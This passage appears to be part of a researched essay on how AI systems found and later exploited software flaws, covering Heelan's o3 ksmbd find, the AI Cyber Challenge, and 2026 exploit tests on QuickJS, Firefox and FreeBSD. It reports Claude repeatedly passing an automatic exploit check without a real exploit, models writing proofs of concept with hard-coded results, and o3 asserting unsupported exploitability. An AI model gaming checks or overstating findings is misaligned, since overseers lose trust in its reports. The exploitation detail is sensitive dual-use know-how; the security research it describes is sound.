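Heelan chose ksmbd, decided which code o3 would see and told it what class of flaw to look for. He also recognised the true report. There were roughly 50 false reports for every true one, and o3 had asserted those too, so someone who didn't know ksmbd could easily have thrown the right one away. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday* made the same point, and thought the real gains would come from automating this sorting.

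o3 did the reasoning about concurrency, which was the hard part of understanding this flaw. It connected the binding of a second connection, the missing count on the user record and the logoff code's incomplete wait, and it put them in an order that produces the error. Heelan had not described the flaw to it and did not know the flaw existed.

One reader told Heelan that the find was unsurprising because the new flaw so closely resembled the one he was testing for, and that language models only predict text and do not reason. The flaws are similar, since ksmbd frees the same kind of record too early in both. But Heelan had not told o3 about either flaw. He gave it code that repeated the same mistake and asked it to look for mistakes of that class. Heelan replied that he was making no claim about human-like understanding and would say the same of a fuzzer that solved a similar problem. He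 found it more useful to treat a model like a fuzzer, drawing many samples and filtering out the nonsense.

That approach needs a good way to separate true reports from false ones, which Heelan did himself in this experiment. Another commenter suggested letting the model send inputs to a running copy of ksmbd with the kernel's sanitizer switched on, which would confirm true reports automatically, much as Project Naptime's controller had done.

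A sanitizer would help less than usual with the logoff flaw, because it can detect the illegal access only if the two threads happen to collide while it is running. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), a study of how well models can reproduce known Linux kernel flaws, gives an idea of how much harder flaws are to trigger when they involve a race. The weaker of two model configurations reproduced 55.3% of ordinary flaws but only 20.8% of those involving a race, while the stronger reproduced 64.5% and 29.2%. Those models were only trying to trigger flaws that developers had already fixed, so even triggering a flaw, the second step of an attack, is often a serious obstacle when timing is involved. In Heelan's experiment, o3 never attempted that step.

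### Later models and better filters

Within months, a researcher writing as noperator found the Kerberos flaw again with far fewer false positives, and described the method in *slice*. The first step was a deliberately loose search of ksmbd's 26,400 lines with CodeQL, a tool that searches source code for patterns without running it. This found 1,722 places where the code might use memory after freeing it. Restricting the search to functions within three calls of each other left 217. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then checked whether each use could follow the freeing and involve the same object, which left 9. The larger GPT-5 examined those in detail and kept one, the Kerberos flaw.

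This worked in all ten runs, at an average cost of $3.35. In one run GPT-5 also reported a second possible flaw, which noperator had not checked. The success rate was much higher than o3's 8 in 100, but noperator had changed both the models and the method, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. Knowing the answer also helped, because noperator could widen the CodeQL search until it caught the right flaw.

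The Kerberos flaw was also easier to find than the logoff flaw, which o3 had found by accident. A single thread can trigger the Kerberos flaw, and a call directly connects the function that frees the record to the one that misuses it. In the logoff flaw, one thread frees the record and another uses it, so a search for functions that call one another might well discard it.

By July 2026, much cheaper models could find many flaws by reading code in this way. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested ten small or inexpensive models on 95 flaws that their company, AISLE, had found with its own AI system. The flaws came from eight projects, including the encryption library OpenSSL but not ksmbd. As in Heelan's experiment, people had narrowed the search beforehand. For each flaw, the models received one to seven files, including the one with the flaw, but no description of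 what was wrong. The best model found 65 of the 95 in four attempts.

The results support Heelan's decision to ask the same question repeatedly. Each model found roughly 12 to 20 more flaws in four attempts than in one. Using four different models once each worked slightly better, with an expected 68 flaws found, because the models missed different flaws. Adding a written briefing about the code made much less difference.

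The models had the most trouble with C, the language of the Linux kernel. The median model found 31% of the flaws in C, compared with 81% of those in JavaScript, and nine of the eleven flaws that every model missed when given the briefing were in C. After several rounds of automated review, the models reported about three or four distinct findings for each known flaw they rediscovered. That is far better than 1 to 50, though the scanner also capped the number of findings per attempt. The models did not have to trigger or exploit any flaws, so these results cover only finding them, as o3 had done in May 2025.

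### What an exploit would still need

o3 began its report by stating that the logoff flaw leads to "arbitrary code execution in kernel context". Nothing in the experiment demonstrated this. Heelan's post describes no exploit, and he told expert exploit developers that "the machines aren't about to replace you". o3 had explained on paper how an attacker could reach the flaw and trigger it, but had done neither.

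The examples in o3's output also do not demonstrate its claim that an attacker could gain a controlled write to kernel memory. They show code reading from the freed user record, for instance to check whether the user is a guest, and the output does not explain how an attacker could turn such a read into a write.

Professional assessors have not agreed on the danger either. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-37899* lists three severity scores out of 10. Red Hat's preliminary score is 4.7, for a difficult attack that requires existing access to the machine and could only crash it. The US National Vulnerability Database's score is 7.8, for an easy attack that requires the same access but could also expose or alter data. The score from the CVE programme's site is 8.8, for an easy attack over the network with the same serious effects. Much of this disagreement is about whether an attacker could do more than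 crash the machine, which o3's report left open.

An attacker would first have to win the race. Controlling both connections helps, because the attacker can send the conflicting requests and try again after a failure. In MITRE's *CVE-2025-37926* (2025), the record of another ksmbd race, Linux's assessors argue that the attack is easy for this reason and because the window can last up to two seconds. But Heelan describes the window in the logoff flaw as short. A badly timed attempt can also crash the server, which limits how often the attacker can try.

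Experienced exploit writers tend to avoid this sort of uncertainty when they can. Doyensec's *ksmbd* (2025) explains how researchers at the security company chose which of the ksmbd bugs they had found to exploit. They started with several use-after-free flaws, because that class has a reputation for being exploitable, but set many aside because exploiting them required precise timing.

An attacker who wins the race can read freed memory, but this is useful only if the attacker controls what that memory contains by then. The kernel keeps separate memory pools for objects of different sizes, so the attacker must get it to place suitable data in the right pool at the right moment. Doyensec's researchers ran into this problem with a different flaw, which made ksmbd free a user record twice. The length of the username determined which pool held the name, and different lengths required different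 techniques. The researchers moved on to another flaw. A remote attacker is further limited to objects that ksmbd creates in response to network requests, while a local attacker can also use system calls to fill kernel memory.

The attacker must also defeat KASLR, the kernel's address randomisation, which is where local and remote attacks differ most. The flaw that Doyensec finally exploited let a client write past the end of a buffer without having to win a race condition. The researchers used it to go from an ordinary account to full control of a machine running Ubuntu 22.04 with the newest kernel that still had the flaw. Their exploit obtained the addresses it needed by corrupting kernel objects that a local program can create and read back. It sometimes took several attempts, and a failed attempt could crash the kernel. They considered a remote version but had no flaw that would leak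 addresses over the network, and judged such an attack "considerably more challenging".

However, a remote attack on ksmbd is possible. The researcher William Liu achieved remote code execution on Linux 6.1.45 by combining two known ksmbd flaws, one that corrupted memory and one that leaked information over the network, according to a summary on a vulnerability-tracking site run by Intruder. The logoff flaw might provide the memory corruption. It could also provide the leak if ksmbd sent some of the freed memory back to the client. Linux's assessors argue that this happens in the race they scored, but o3 did not identify any such leak.

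The Kerberos flaw that Heelan found by hand looks easier to exploit than the one o3 found. In MITRE's *CVE-2025-37778* (2025), Linux's assessors rate its severity 9.8 out of 10. They note that an attacker can trigger the error reliably, without a race, and needs no password if the server admits guests. They also argue that ksmbd can free the same record twice, which gives an attacker a plausible route from reading freed memory to corrupting it. This argument is based on the source code, and an attacker would still have to get past the same mitigations.

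## What the finds of 2024 and 2025 could show about exploitation

Neither Google nor Heelan reported an exploit that an AI system had built from its own finds. Anyone who wanted to judge in 2025 whether such systems could attack a browser or a kernel therefore had to infer it from the finds themselves. A natural inference goes like this:

1. The model found a real flaw in hardened code.
2. Finding such a flaw takes a deep understanding of the code.
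3. Exploiting a flaw takes the same understanding.
4. So the model can write exploits, or soon will.

The first premise is mostly sound, because the AI systems did find real flaws. "Hardened" describes V8 and WebKit better than ksmbd or the new SQLite code, but Google has published very little about how Big Sleep found its browser flaws. The other two premises are more doubtful.

### What fuzzers find without understanding

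Fuzzers have been finding flaws in the same software for years. Google (2019) reported that ClusterFuzz, the system that runs its fuzzers, had found more than 16,000 bugs in Chrome. *Beyond Crash-to-Patch* (2026), a study of how kernel fixes develop, reports that syzbot has recorded over 7,000 Linux kernel bugs that developers have since fixed. Many of these bugs are vulnerabilities, though many others are not. Fuzzers work without information about a program's purpose, and they do not exploit the bugs they find.

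Finding a flaw and working out how to exploit it can be separate steps, as one Android case shows. The fuzzer syzbot found CVE-2019-2215, a use-after-free that lets an attacker take full control of most Android devices. Linux's developers fixed it in 52 days, but the fix then took more than a year to reach Android's versions of the kernel because nobody had recognised how serious the flaw was. According to *SyzScope* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2021), Google began to appreciate the danger only after people had worked out how to exploit the flaw and were using it in attacks.

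So a find alone is not evidence of understanding, but language models don't find flaws the way fuzzers do. A fuzzer that crashed ksmbd would have produced only an input and a crash record, whereas o3 explained the flaw. In a passage that Willison quoted, Heelan credited o3 with understanding how connections to the server share objects, which an exploit writer would also need to understand.

The difference is even clearer in a flaw that Claude Opus 4.6 later found in CGIF, a library for GIF images. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues described it for Anthropic in February 2026. The library reserved space on the assumption that compressed data would never be larger than the original. That is nearly always true, but GIF's compression method keeps a table of repeated sequences and has to insert an extra marker when the table fills up. Claude found that an image could trigger enough of these markers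 to make the compressed data outgrow its reserved space. The Anthropic team points out that tests could run every line and every branch of the library and still miss the flaw, because triggering it takes a particular sequence of operations.

This is a good reply to the fuzzer comparison, so a language model's find deserves more weight than a fuzzer's. How much more depends on whether the model understood the flaw before it saw the crash. Claude seems to have understood the CGIF flaw beforehand. Big Sleep's explanation of the SQLite flaw was vague until the program crashed, so that find is closer to what a well-targeted fuzzer might have produced.

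### Reading source code and controlling a running program

Even if the model understands the flaw, this suggests it could write an exploit only if exploitation draws on the same understanding, and Wang and colleagues give reasons to doubt that. They write that most earlier security tests for AI mainly require reasoning about source code. An exploit writer also has to predict how the running program lays out its memory, what the processor's registers hold at a given instruction, and which inputs satisfy several tight constraints at once. For example, a person can explain the ksmbd logoff flaw without knowing how large the user record is or what the kernel is likely to put in its place, but an exploit depends on both.

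Results for Opus 4.6, the model that found the CGIF flaw, suggest that a model can be much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues reported that it had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software, all of which people had validated. Wang and colleagues gave the model 898 known flaws, each with an input that triggered the flaw. With the standard mitigations switched off, it exploited 15 of them within two hours. None of those 15 exploits worked with the mitigations switched on. Extending the time limit to six hours made almost no difference.

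The comparison is rough because the two groups used different software, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit. Even so, these results suggest that a model can find many serious flaws without being nearly as good at exploiting them.

### What lies between a crash and an exploit

Researchers tried to automate the steps after a crash before language models were good at them, and their work shows what those steps involve. Zou and colleagues built SyzScope to find out how dangerous the seemingly less serious kernel bugs found by syzbot were.

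In one case, a loop in the kernel's networking code ran past the end of an array. The sanitizer stopped the kernel at the first illegal read, so syzbot reported a bad read. Without the sanitizer, the kernel would almost certainly have crashed a few lines later, because it would have used the value it had just read as an address, and that value would not have been a valid one. But an attacker who controlled the neighbouring memory could supply a valid address. The same code would then write to a location the attacker chose and later call a function at another address the attacker supplied. Zou and colleagues wrote an exploit that made the kernel run code at an address they chose. The developers had taken almost four months to fix the bug, and nobody had given it a CVE number.

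SyzScope automatically checks whether bugs that look low-risk have more serious consequences. It lets the kernel continue after the first error and, where a fix exists to check against, tries variations on the original input. It then uses symbolic execution, which treats the memory an attacker might control as unknowns and works out which values would lead the program down a dangerous path. Of 1,170 bugs that had looked low-risk, 183 turned out to give an attacker much stronger capabilities. In 173 of them an attacker could gain some form of illegal write, and in 42 the kernel would call a function at an address the attacker could influence.

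Bugs that first appeared as illegal reads of freed or out-of-bounds memory were much more likely to turn out to give an attacker a stronger capability. This was true of 137 of those 287 bugs, compared with 46 of the other 883. The ksmbd logoff flaw also begins with a read of freed memory, so o3's unsupported claim that it could lead to a controlled write was plausible. But a base rate of roughly half doesn't show how the flaw would produce that write.

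A crash report can understate a flaw as well as exaggerate it. In *SoK*, Bai, She and colleagues (2026) examined 6,946 fixed syzbot bugs and found that about a quarter had harmless-looking symptoms, such as a warning or a hang. In 10.8% of those cases, the fix changed code that mattered for memory safety.

SyzScope's output is still far from a full exploit. The tool assumes that the attacker can fill the relevant memory with any data they like, which is often the hardest part in practice. Zou and colleagues write that an exploit would also need a reliable way to arrange kernel memory, and ways to bypass KASLR and two processor features that stop the kernel from executing code or accessing data in a user program's memory.

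Other researchers have automated parts of that remaining work. The programs FUZE and KOOBE start from an input that triggers a kernel bug and try to turn it into an exploit, FUZE for use-after-free flaws and KOOBE for out-of-bounds writes. For ordinary programs, *Detecting Exploit Primitives Automatically for Heap Vulnerabilities on Binary Programs* (2022) describes REX, which handles only simple overflows on the stack (the memory that holds a function's temporary data), and Revery, which looks for exploitable states on paths other than the one that crashed. MAZE tries to produce a required arrangement of the heap. Heelan worked on heap arrangement years before he tried o3, in *Automatic Heap Layout Manipulation for Exploitation* (2018), written with Tom Melham and Daniel Kroening. A year later the three published Gollum, a system for exploiting heap overflows in interpreters, which *Automated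 Exploit and Security Test Generation* (2025) lists among earlier work.

These programs can produce working exploits, or important parts of them, without a general understanding of code because they rely on many assumptions. Wang and colleagues note that the programs tend to require a particular class of flaw, a fixed form of exploit, or an environment with defences switched off or memory already arranged. KOOBE, for instance, cannot use a flaw until someone has shown that it allows an out-of-bounds write.

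The understanding that helps a model find a flaw is not enough to exploit it, and in narrow cases is not needed. Much of exploitation is search with exact feedback, and a model that can run a debugger and write its own search programs may do this search far better than one that can only read code. An experiment like Heelan's, in which o3 had no tools, could not reveal that ability even if the model had it.

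### How much a find should change an estimate

The finds are still some evidence that a system can build full chains, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI systems can build full chains. If the probability of producing a publicised find in hardened code is 0.9 for those systems and 0.6 for the rest, then 90 of the capable systems and 540 of the others would produce a find. A find would therefore raise the probability that a system can build full chains from 10% to about 14% (90 out of 630).

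Now suppose the evidence is a demonstrated escape from a browser's sandbox. Half of the capable systems produce one, perhaps because nobody asks the rest to try. Only 2% of the other systems do, since a system that can escape a sandbox can usually manage the other steps too. Escapes therefore come from 50 capable systems and 18 others, so the chance that a system that produces one is capable rises to about 74%.

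| Evidence (invented numbers) | Probability if the system can build full chains | Probability if it cannot | A 10% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A find in hardened code | 0.9 | 0.6 | About 14% |
| A demonstrated sandbox escape | 0.5 | 0.02 | About 74% |

A find is very likely if the system can build full chains, but it is weak evidence of that ability because it is also likely if the system can't. The sandbox escape is less likely in both cases, but it is much stronger evidence because it is 25 times as likely if the system can build full chains as if it can't, compared with 1.5 times for a find.

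The result depends mostly on the choice of 0.6, and people could reasonably disagree about that number. Someone who thought in 2024 that only a system with exceptional skill could find a flaw in V8 might have chosen 0.1, and a find would then have raised the estimate from 10% to 50%. As more systems without much exploitation ability find flaws, the probability that such a system will find one goes up, and each new find becomes weaker evidence of exploitation ability.

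Once an agent has found one flaw in V8, it will probably find more whether or not it can exploit them, so later finds mostly confirm that it is good at finding flaws. Multiplying the odds that it can build full exploits by 1.5 for each of Big Sleep's 19 browser flaws would therefore overstate the evidence.

### Why published finds can mislead

The calculation also assumes that the finds are a fair sample of what the system can do, which they usually are not. Companies announce finds but seldom report how many searches found nothing. A system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a flaw on each attempt has about a 99% chance of finding at least one in 5,000 attempts. Someone who reads only the announcement can't tell it from a system that succeeds on its first attempt. Heelan, unusually, published his failures.

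People also choose where the system looks, as Heelan did with ksmbd and Google's staff did with SQLite. Known bugs can narrow the search further, sometimes without anyone intending it. When Carlini and colleagues asked Claude to find flaws in GhostScript, a program for processing PDF and PostScript files, it tried fuzzing and then reading the code, without success. It then searched the project's history, found an earlier security fix and looked for similar code that the fix had missed. Human researchers do this too, and it takes skill, but a hint about where a flaw is does little to help anyone exploit it.

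Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 could rediscover a high percentage of old Firefox flaws, but wasn't sure how far to trust the result because some of those flaws might have been in the model's training data.

Claims that a flaw is exploitable often come without a demonstration, as they did for the SQLite and ksmbd flaws, and even an apparent demonstration can be wrong. *PoC-Gym* (2026) had models write proofs of concept for 20 known vulnerabilities in Java software. Many seemed to work when run but did not trigger the real flaw. Some of these had the expected result written into them, and others simulated a vulnerability of their own. Checking which parts of the program had run exposed many of these failures.

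A subtler bias comes from the kinds of flaws that researchers look for. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory corruption because it is relatively easy to confirm. It crashes the program or triggers a sanitizer report, whereas a logic error can leave the program running normally. With an automatic check for memory corruption, a model can guess many times and keep only the correct guesses. Exploit writers can test whether the finished attack works, but they have much less feedback along the way. Wang and colleagues observe that in kernel exploitation, a crash gives very little information about what went wrong. A model can therefore be good at finding flaws because checks remove its mistakes, yet do poorly at the steps of an exploit that lack such checks.

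All of these effects make the finds look like better evidence of exploitation ability than they are, but one large effect works the other way. Defenders normally stop once they have shown that a flaw is real, because an exploit takes time to build, is dangerous to keep and rarely speeds up the fix. If nobody asked the system for an exploit, the lack of one is very weak evidence that it couldn't build one.

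The absence of a public exploit is much stronger evidence that a system can't build one if someone tried and failed. In the same invented example, the estimated probability that the system can build full chains was 14% after the find. If a capable system had only a 5% chance of showing this publicly, because its owners hardly ever ask it to, the absence of an exploit would lower the estimate by less than one percentage point. If the owners had made a serious attempt, with a 50% chance of success for a capable system, their failure would lower it to about 8%.

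A model that fails to build an exploit may still be able to build one. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up early after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable. GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks for safety reasons, even though the researchers had arranged for the usual safety filters to be off.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

A competition can avoid some of these problems, because the organisers choose the targets and count the flaws that everyone misses. The largest competition in this period was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In its final, in August 2025, systems from seven teams had to work for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

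The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, including curl and Wireshark. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%). DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws, so some accounts give lower percentages. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 37% and patched 25%.

The systems earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a patch. They could also earn points for judging other tools' warnings and for matching related findings. They earned no points for an exploit, so the competition tested only the first two steps of an attack, though on a large scale.

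The term "exploit agent" can be misleading. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a detailed study of the final, reports that some teams divided the work between a "reach agent", which got the program to run the faulty code, and an "exploit agent", which triggered the flaw. The exploit agent produced a proof of concept, not a full exploit.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how many of the planted flaws could be found without AI. They ran ordinary fuzzers in parallel, under good laboratory conditions, for up to six hours on each target. Over three rounds, the fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The competing systems found 54 flaws, of which the fuzzers found 32 and missed 22. The organisers had deliberately made some of the 32 easy to find, because they wanted to test patching.

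Those 22 flaws are the best evidence from the competition that models were reasoning about code. To trigger some of them, a system had to produce valid spreadsheets or PDF files, or work out what an input would look like after the program had decompressed or decoded it. Zhang and colleagues credit the language models for most of this advantage. But 15 of the 22 came from tasks in which, under the competition's rules, the system received a recent code change and knew that any planted flaw would be in it. The same kind of hint had helped Big Sleep with SQLite.

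No system triggered either of two flaws in curl that required several exact transformations in a row, one of them involving encryption. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to small errors that accumulated from step to step, and suggest that tools for checking intermediate results could help. Exploits also depend on long sequences of exact steps, so the same weakness would probably have made them harder to build. The final ranking is a poor measure of any kind of skill, because the biggest differences in score came from systems that crashed or ran out of disk space.

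The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, while Zhang and colleagues list 25 in ten projects. Only six of DARPA's 18 were in C, where the kind of memory corruption that matters in browsers and kernels is common. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that the teams patched 11 of the 18, all 11 of them in Java.

DARPA also publicised an average cost of $152 per successful task. A task could be a triggering input, a patch, a judgement on a warning or a set of matched findings, so $152 is not the cost of finding a flaw. The teams spent about $359,000 in all, or roughly $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws they found, though that money also paid for the patches.

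DARPA had tested automated exploitation before, in its Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its 2025 system for DARPA's later competition, explains that machines in the earlier contest found, exploited and patched flaws with no human help. The programs were simplified, though, and ran on a computer architecture invented for the contest. The later competition used real software but did not test exploitation.

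### What researchers expected at the time

The most enthusiastic claims in 2025 were mainly about defence. Kathleen Fisher of DARPA said the AI Cyber Challenge had "fundamentally changed our understanding of what is possible" in finding and, more importantly, fixing vulnerabilities, according to Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025). Andrew Carney, who managed the competition, said sceptics had become advocates. The results support both statements reasonably well, but neither is about building attacks.

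Heelan thought there was a reasonable chance that o3 could solve, or help solve, any problem that fits into fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Parts of an exploit might fit within that limit. But he did not expect such models to replace expert exploit developers soon.

Anthropic's assessment in 2025 was similarly mixed. It wrote that Claude lagged behind the best human teams on the hardest challenges, but by that autumn it believed AI's effect on cybersecurity had reached an inflection point.

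The disagreement was therefore more about how soon models might build full chains than about whether they already could. Those who expected it soon could point to how quickly models had improved at finding vulnerabilities. o3 had sometimes found a flaw that Claude Sonnet 3.5 always missed, and the AI Cyber Challenge teams had more than doubled their success rate in a year. If the cause was a general improvement in reasoning and programming, exploitation would probably improve too, even if it started from a much lower level. This argument is better than the one from understanding because it doesn't require finding and exploiting flaws to be the same skill, only that the two improve for similar reasons. It doesn't show when models would be able to build full chains.

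Sceptics could point to the history of automatic exploit generation. Machines had exploited simplified programs in 2016, but nine years later exploiting browsers and kernels was still work for specialists. Neither side had much direct measurement. As late as May 2025, *Good News for Script Kiddies?* (2025) presented itself as the first systematic study of how well language models generate exploits, and one of its two research questions was whether the models would comply with requests to generate them.

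## January to April 2026: models are asked to exploit what they found

Measurements improved in early 2026, when researchers began asking models for working exploits. Heelan published the first of these measurements in January, in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. He built agents on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and asked them to exploit a zero-day in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine.

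### A small JavaScript engine

Another of Heelan's agents had found the QuickJS flaw. According to *Anamnesis*, the experiment's repository, the agents that wrote the exploits started with a bug report and an input that triggered the flaw, so the first two steps of the attack were already done. They had to work out the rest themselves because nobody had published an exploit for the flaw.

Heelan set six scenarios, which differed in which mitigations were on and what the exploit had to do, such as open a command shell or connect back to an attacker's server. He also set constraints, such as forbidding the agents to assume a known heap layout. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. Together, the agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. Most scenarios took them less than an hour, and an Opus 4.5 run that used its whole budget cost about $30.

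In the hardest scenario, the exploit had to write a file. Heelan had removed every function QuickJS offers for using files, and a filter stopped the exploit from starting a shell to write the file. ASLR was on, and so were two defences that restrict where a hijacked program can jump next. GPT-5.2's exploit still wrote the file, by chaining seven function calls through code that runs when a program exits. The successful run took just over three hours and cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other agents Heelan ran alongside it.

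The agents used known gaps in the mitigations, as human exploit writers usually do, and did not break any mitigation in a new way. Heelan thinks exploit writing suits AI agents well because a program can check the result. For example, QuickJS normally can't open a network connection, so if running the exploit opens one, the exploit works. The agent can also do all its searching on a private copy of the target, where mistakes do no harm. He expects that the number of exploits a group can write will soon be limited more by its computing power than by its number of hackers.

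QuickJS had strong mitigations in this experiment, but it is not hardened code in the sense used here. Heelan estimates that it has a tenth as much code as the engines in Chrome and Firefox, and at most a tenth of the complexity. It also ran outside a browser, so the agents did not have to get past anything like Chrome's two sandboxes. Heelan concluded that models could probably exploit the larger engines already or would soon, but that nobody could be sure without trying. He urged AI companies to run their agents against Firefox and the Linux kernel and publish the number of exploits, even if it was zero. heise online's *AI and Security* praised him for releasing his prompts and tools, which let others check the work.

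### Opus 4.6 finds flaws in Firefox and tries to exploit them

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software. It had ordinary tools such as debuggers and fuzzers but no harness designed for the task. One flaw was in OpenSC, a program for smart cards. Fuzzers seldom reached the affected code because many conditions had to hold first. According to Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, Claude searched for a text-joining operation that programmers often misuse and found a place where the joined text could outgrow its buffer.

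Firefox was a harder target. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which Opus 4.6 worked through nearly 6,000 of the browser's source files. After 20 minutes, the model reported its first use-after-free. Anthropic sent Mozilla, which makes Firefox, 112 reports, including 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of these as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in Firefox in all of 2025.

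Anthropic then gave Opus 4.6 the flaws the model had found and asked it to exploit them. To succeed, an exploit had to read a secret file on a test machine and write a copy elsewhere, which JavaScript in a browser can't normally do. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in about 350 runs, which cost roughly $4,000. Five other Anthropic models, including Opus 4.5, never succeeded.

The test was much easier than attacking Firefox itself. The exploit ran in a stripped-down copy of Firefox's JavaScript engine, which stood in for the process that displays a page. Anthropic had removed the process sandbox and some other defences, which it did not list, and it gave the model varied hints about which code to examine. The model's two exploits reached code execution, the fifth of the six steps, without having to escape a sandbox. Anthropic had to tighten its automatic check several times because Claude kept finding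 ways to pass without a real exploit.

Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) analysed one of the successful exploits in *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit*. The flaw was in Firefox's support for WebAssembly, a format for running compiled code in web pages. When one WebAssembly module calls a function in another, both must agree on the types of the values passed between them. An optimisation skipped this check for some functions, so one module could send a plain number that the other would treat as the location of an object. The crashing input that Claude started from already did this, so it was close to being a primitive. Claude did not have to arrange the heap or combine several flaws, which the team suspects made this flaw easier to exploit than the others.

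Anthropic concluded that Claude was "much better at finding these bugs than it is at exploiting them", and that finding them cost about a tenth as much. This was the first clear measurement of the gap between finding and exploiting browser flaws, because one model had attempted both tasks on the same flaws. But nobody yet knew how many of the flaws were exploitable, so Opus 4.6's two successes didn't show how far it fell short of what was possible. Anthropic expected the gap between finding and exploiting to close before long.

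### Mythos Preview takes the same test

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, a month after publishing the Firefox results, and gave access only to selected partners. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model produced 181 working exploits in the Firefox test and gained partial control of the program in another 29 runs. The sandbox and other defences were still off.

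The large difference between 181 and 2 shows more about reliability than about how many flaws each model could exploit. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks, explains that the test had become a standard one with 250 runs. Each run started from one of 50 groups of crashes, but the model could switch to another. Almost every successful run used the same two flaws, so the 181 exploits are mostly repeated solutions to two problems. Choosing the most promising flaw is part of an exploit writer's job, so settling on these two still counts in the model's favour.

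Anthropic therefore ran the test again without those two flaws. *Firefox 147*, a web page summarising this part of the system card, gives the success rates from its charts:

| Model | Working exploit, all flaws | Working exploit, two flaws removed | At least partial control, all flaws | At least partial control, two flaws removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 0% | 0.8% | 4.4% | 12.0% |
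| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | About 0% | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 4.4% | 84.0% | 85.2% |

Without the two easiest flaws, Mythos Preview still gained partial control in most runs but rarely turned that into a working exploit. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one. That is a large improvement in two months, but much smaller than the ratio of 181 to 2. At least three of the flaws that Opus 4.6 failed to exploit were therefore exploitable.

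A second Anthropic test covered both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Each model got one run at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, and Anthropic graded the worst crash it caused. The grades ranged from a basic crash to complete control over which instructions the program executes. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each got past the two mildest grades only once. Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs, but another 595 of its crashes stayed at the two mildest grades, so it turned fewer than one crash in fifty into complete control. Some of the other crashes may not have been exploitable, and a single run gave the model little chance to exploit the rest.

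*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) says that the best models in February could barely develop exploits, even in simulated settings with most defences off. That fits Opus 4.6's results on Firefox but understates what models could do at the time, since GPT-5.2 had already bypassed several defences at once on QuickJS.

### Remote control of FreeBSD

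Carlini and colleagues also asked Mythos Preview to find and exploit zero-days in real systems. They state that all the targets were "fully hardened", with every defence switched on, though some systems have stronger defences than others.

The most fully described exploit was for FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers. The 17-year-old flaw was in NFS, a file server that runs inside the kernel. When a client used a certain method to prove its identity, the kernel copied up to 400 bytes of the client's message into a space with room for 96. An attacker could therefore overwrite the memory beyond that space, including the address of the code the kernel would run next.

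Mythos Preview found the flaw while scanning hundreds of files over several hours. It then wrote an exploit that let someone with no account on the server log in over the network as root, the administrator account with full control of the system. The attack was too large for one message, so the model split it across six. According to Carlini and colleagues, no human took part after the initial request to find flaws and write exploits for the worst ones.

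The attack used a single flaw to get from the network into the kernel, but it faced few defences. FreeBSD does not randomise the location of its kernel, so the exploit did not need to leak an address. Compilers can place a secret value beside a buffer to detect an overrun, but FreeBSD's settings did this only for functions with arrays of characters. The faulty function stored its data as integers, so it had no such protection. Carlini and colleagues admit that they might have judged the flaw unexploitable from the source code, because they would have expected the function to be protected.

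Outsiders could check this exploit better than any of the others. FreeBSD published an advisory on 26 March, and three days later the security company Calif asked Claude (Opus 4.6, according to Carlini and colleagues) to write an exploit from it. Calif's *MAD Bugs* reports that Claude produced two working exploits in about four hours of working time, and lists the 44 prompts a person typed. Many of these concerned the test machine or the write-up, but others steered the attack, for example by telling Claude to work in stages and rejecting ideas that required existing access to the server.

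Calif had also privately seen another exploit that added a login key for the attacker in six rounds. This matches Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview's exploit, so at least one outside company had probably seen it. Because Calif's own exploit came before the Mythos announcement, some sceptics saw it as evidence that the new model was hype. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* sets out the timeline, but also reports that Carlini confirmed by email that he had used Mythos Preview to find the flaw.

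Calif's *The Taking of FreeBSD One Two Three* describes 39 confirmed findings that Opus 4.6 produced in FreeBSD in March. Three of them became working exploits that gave a remote attacker root, again with recorded human prompts. So a model that almost always failed to exploit Firefox, even with the sandbox off, could help a skilled person take over FreeBSD. A FreeBSD exploit is weaker evidence about current browsers or Linux than its effect on the machine might suggest.

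### Linux from a local account

Mythos Preview, which took over FreeBSD from the network without help, found Linux kernel flaws that a remote attacker could trigger. But even after several thousand scans, it had not managed to exploit any of them remotely, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the kernel's layered defences.

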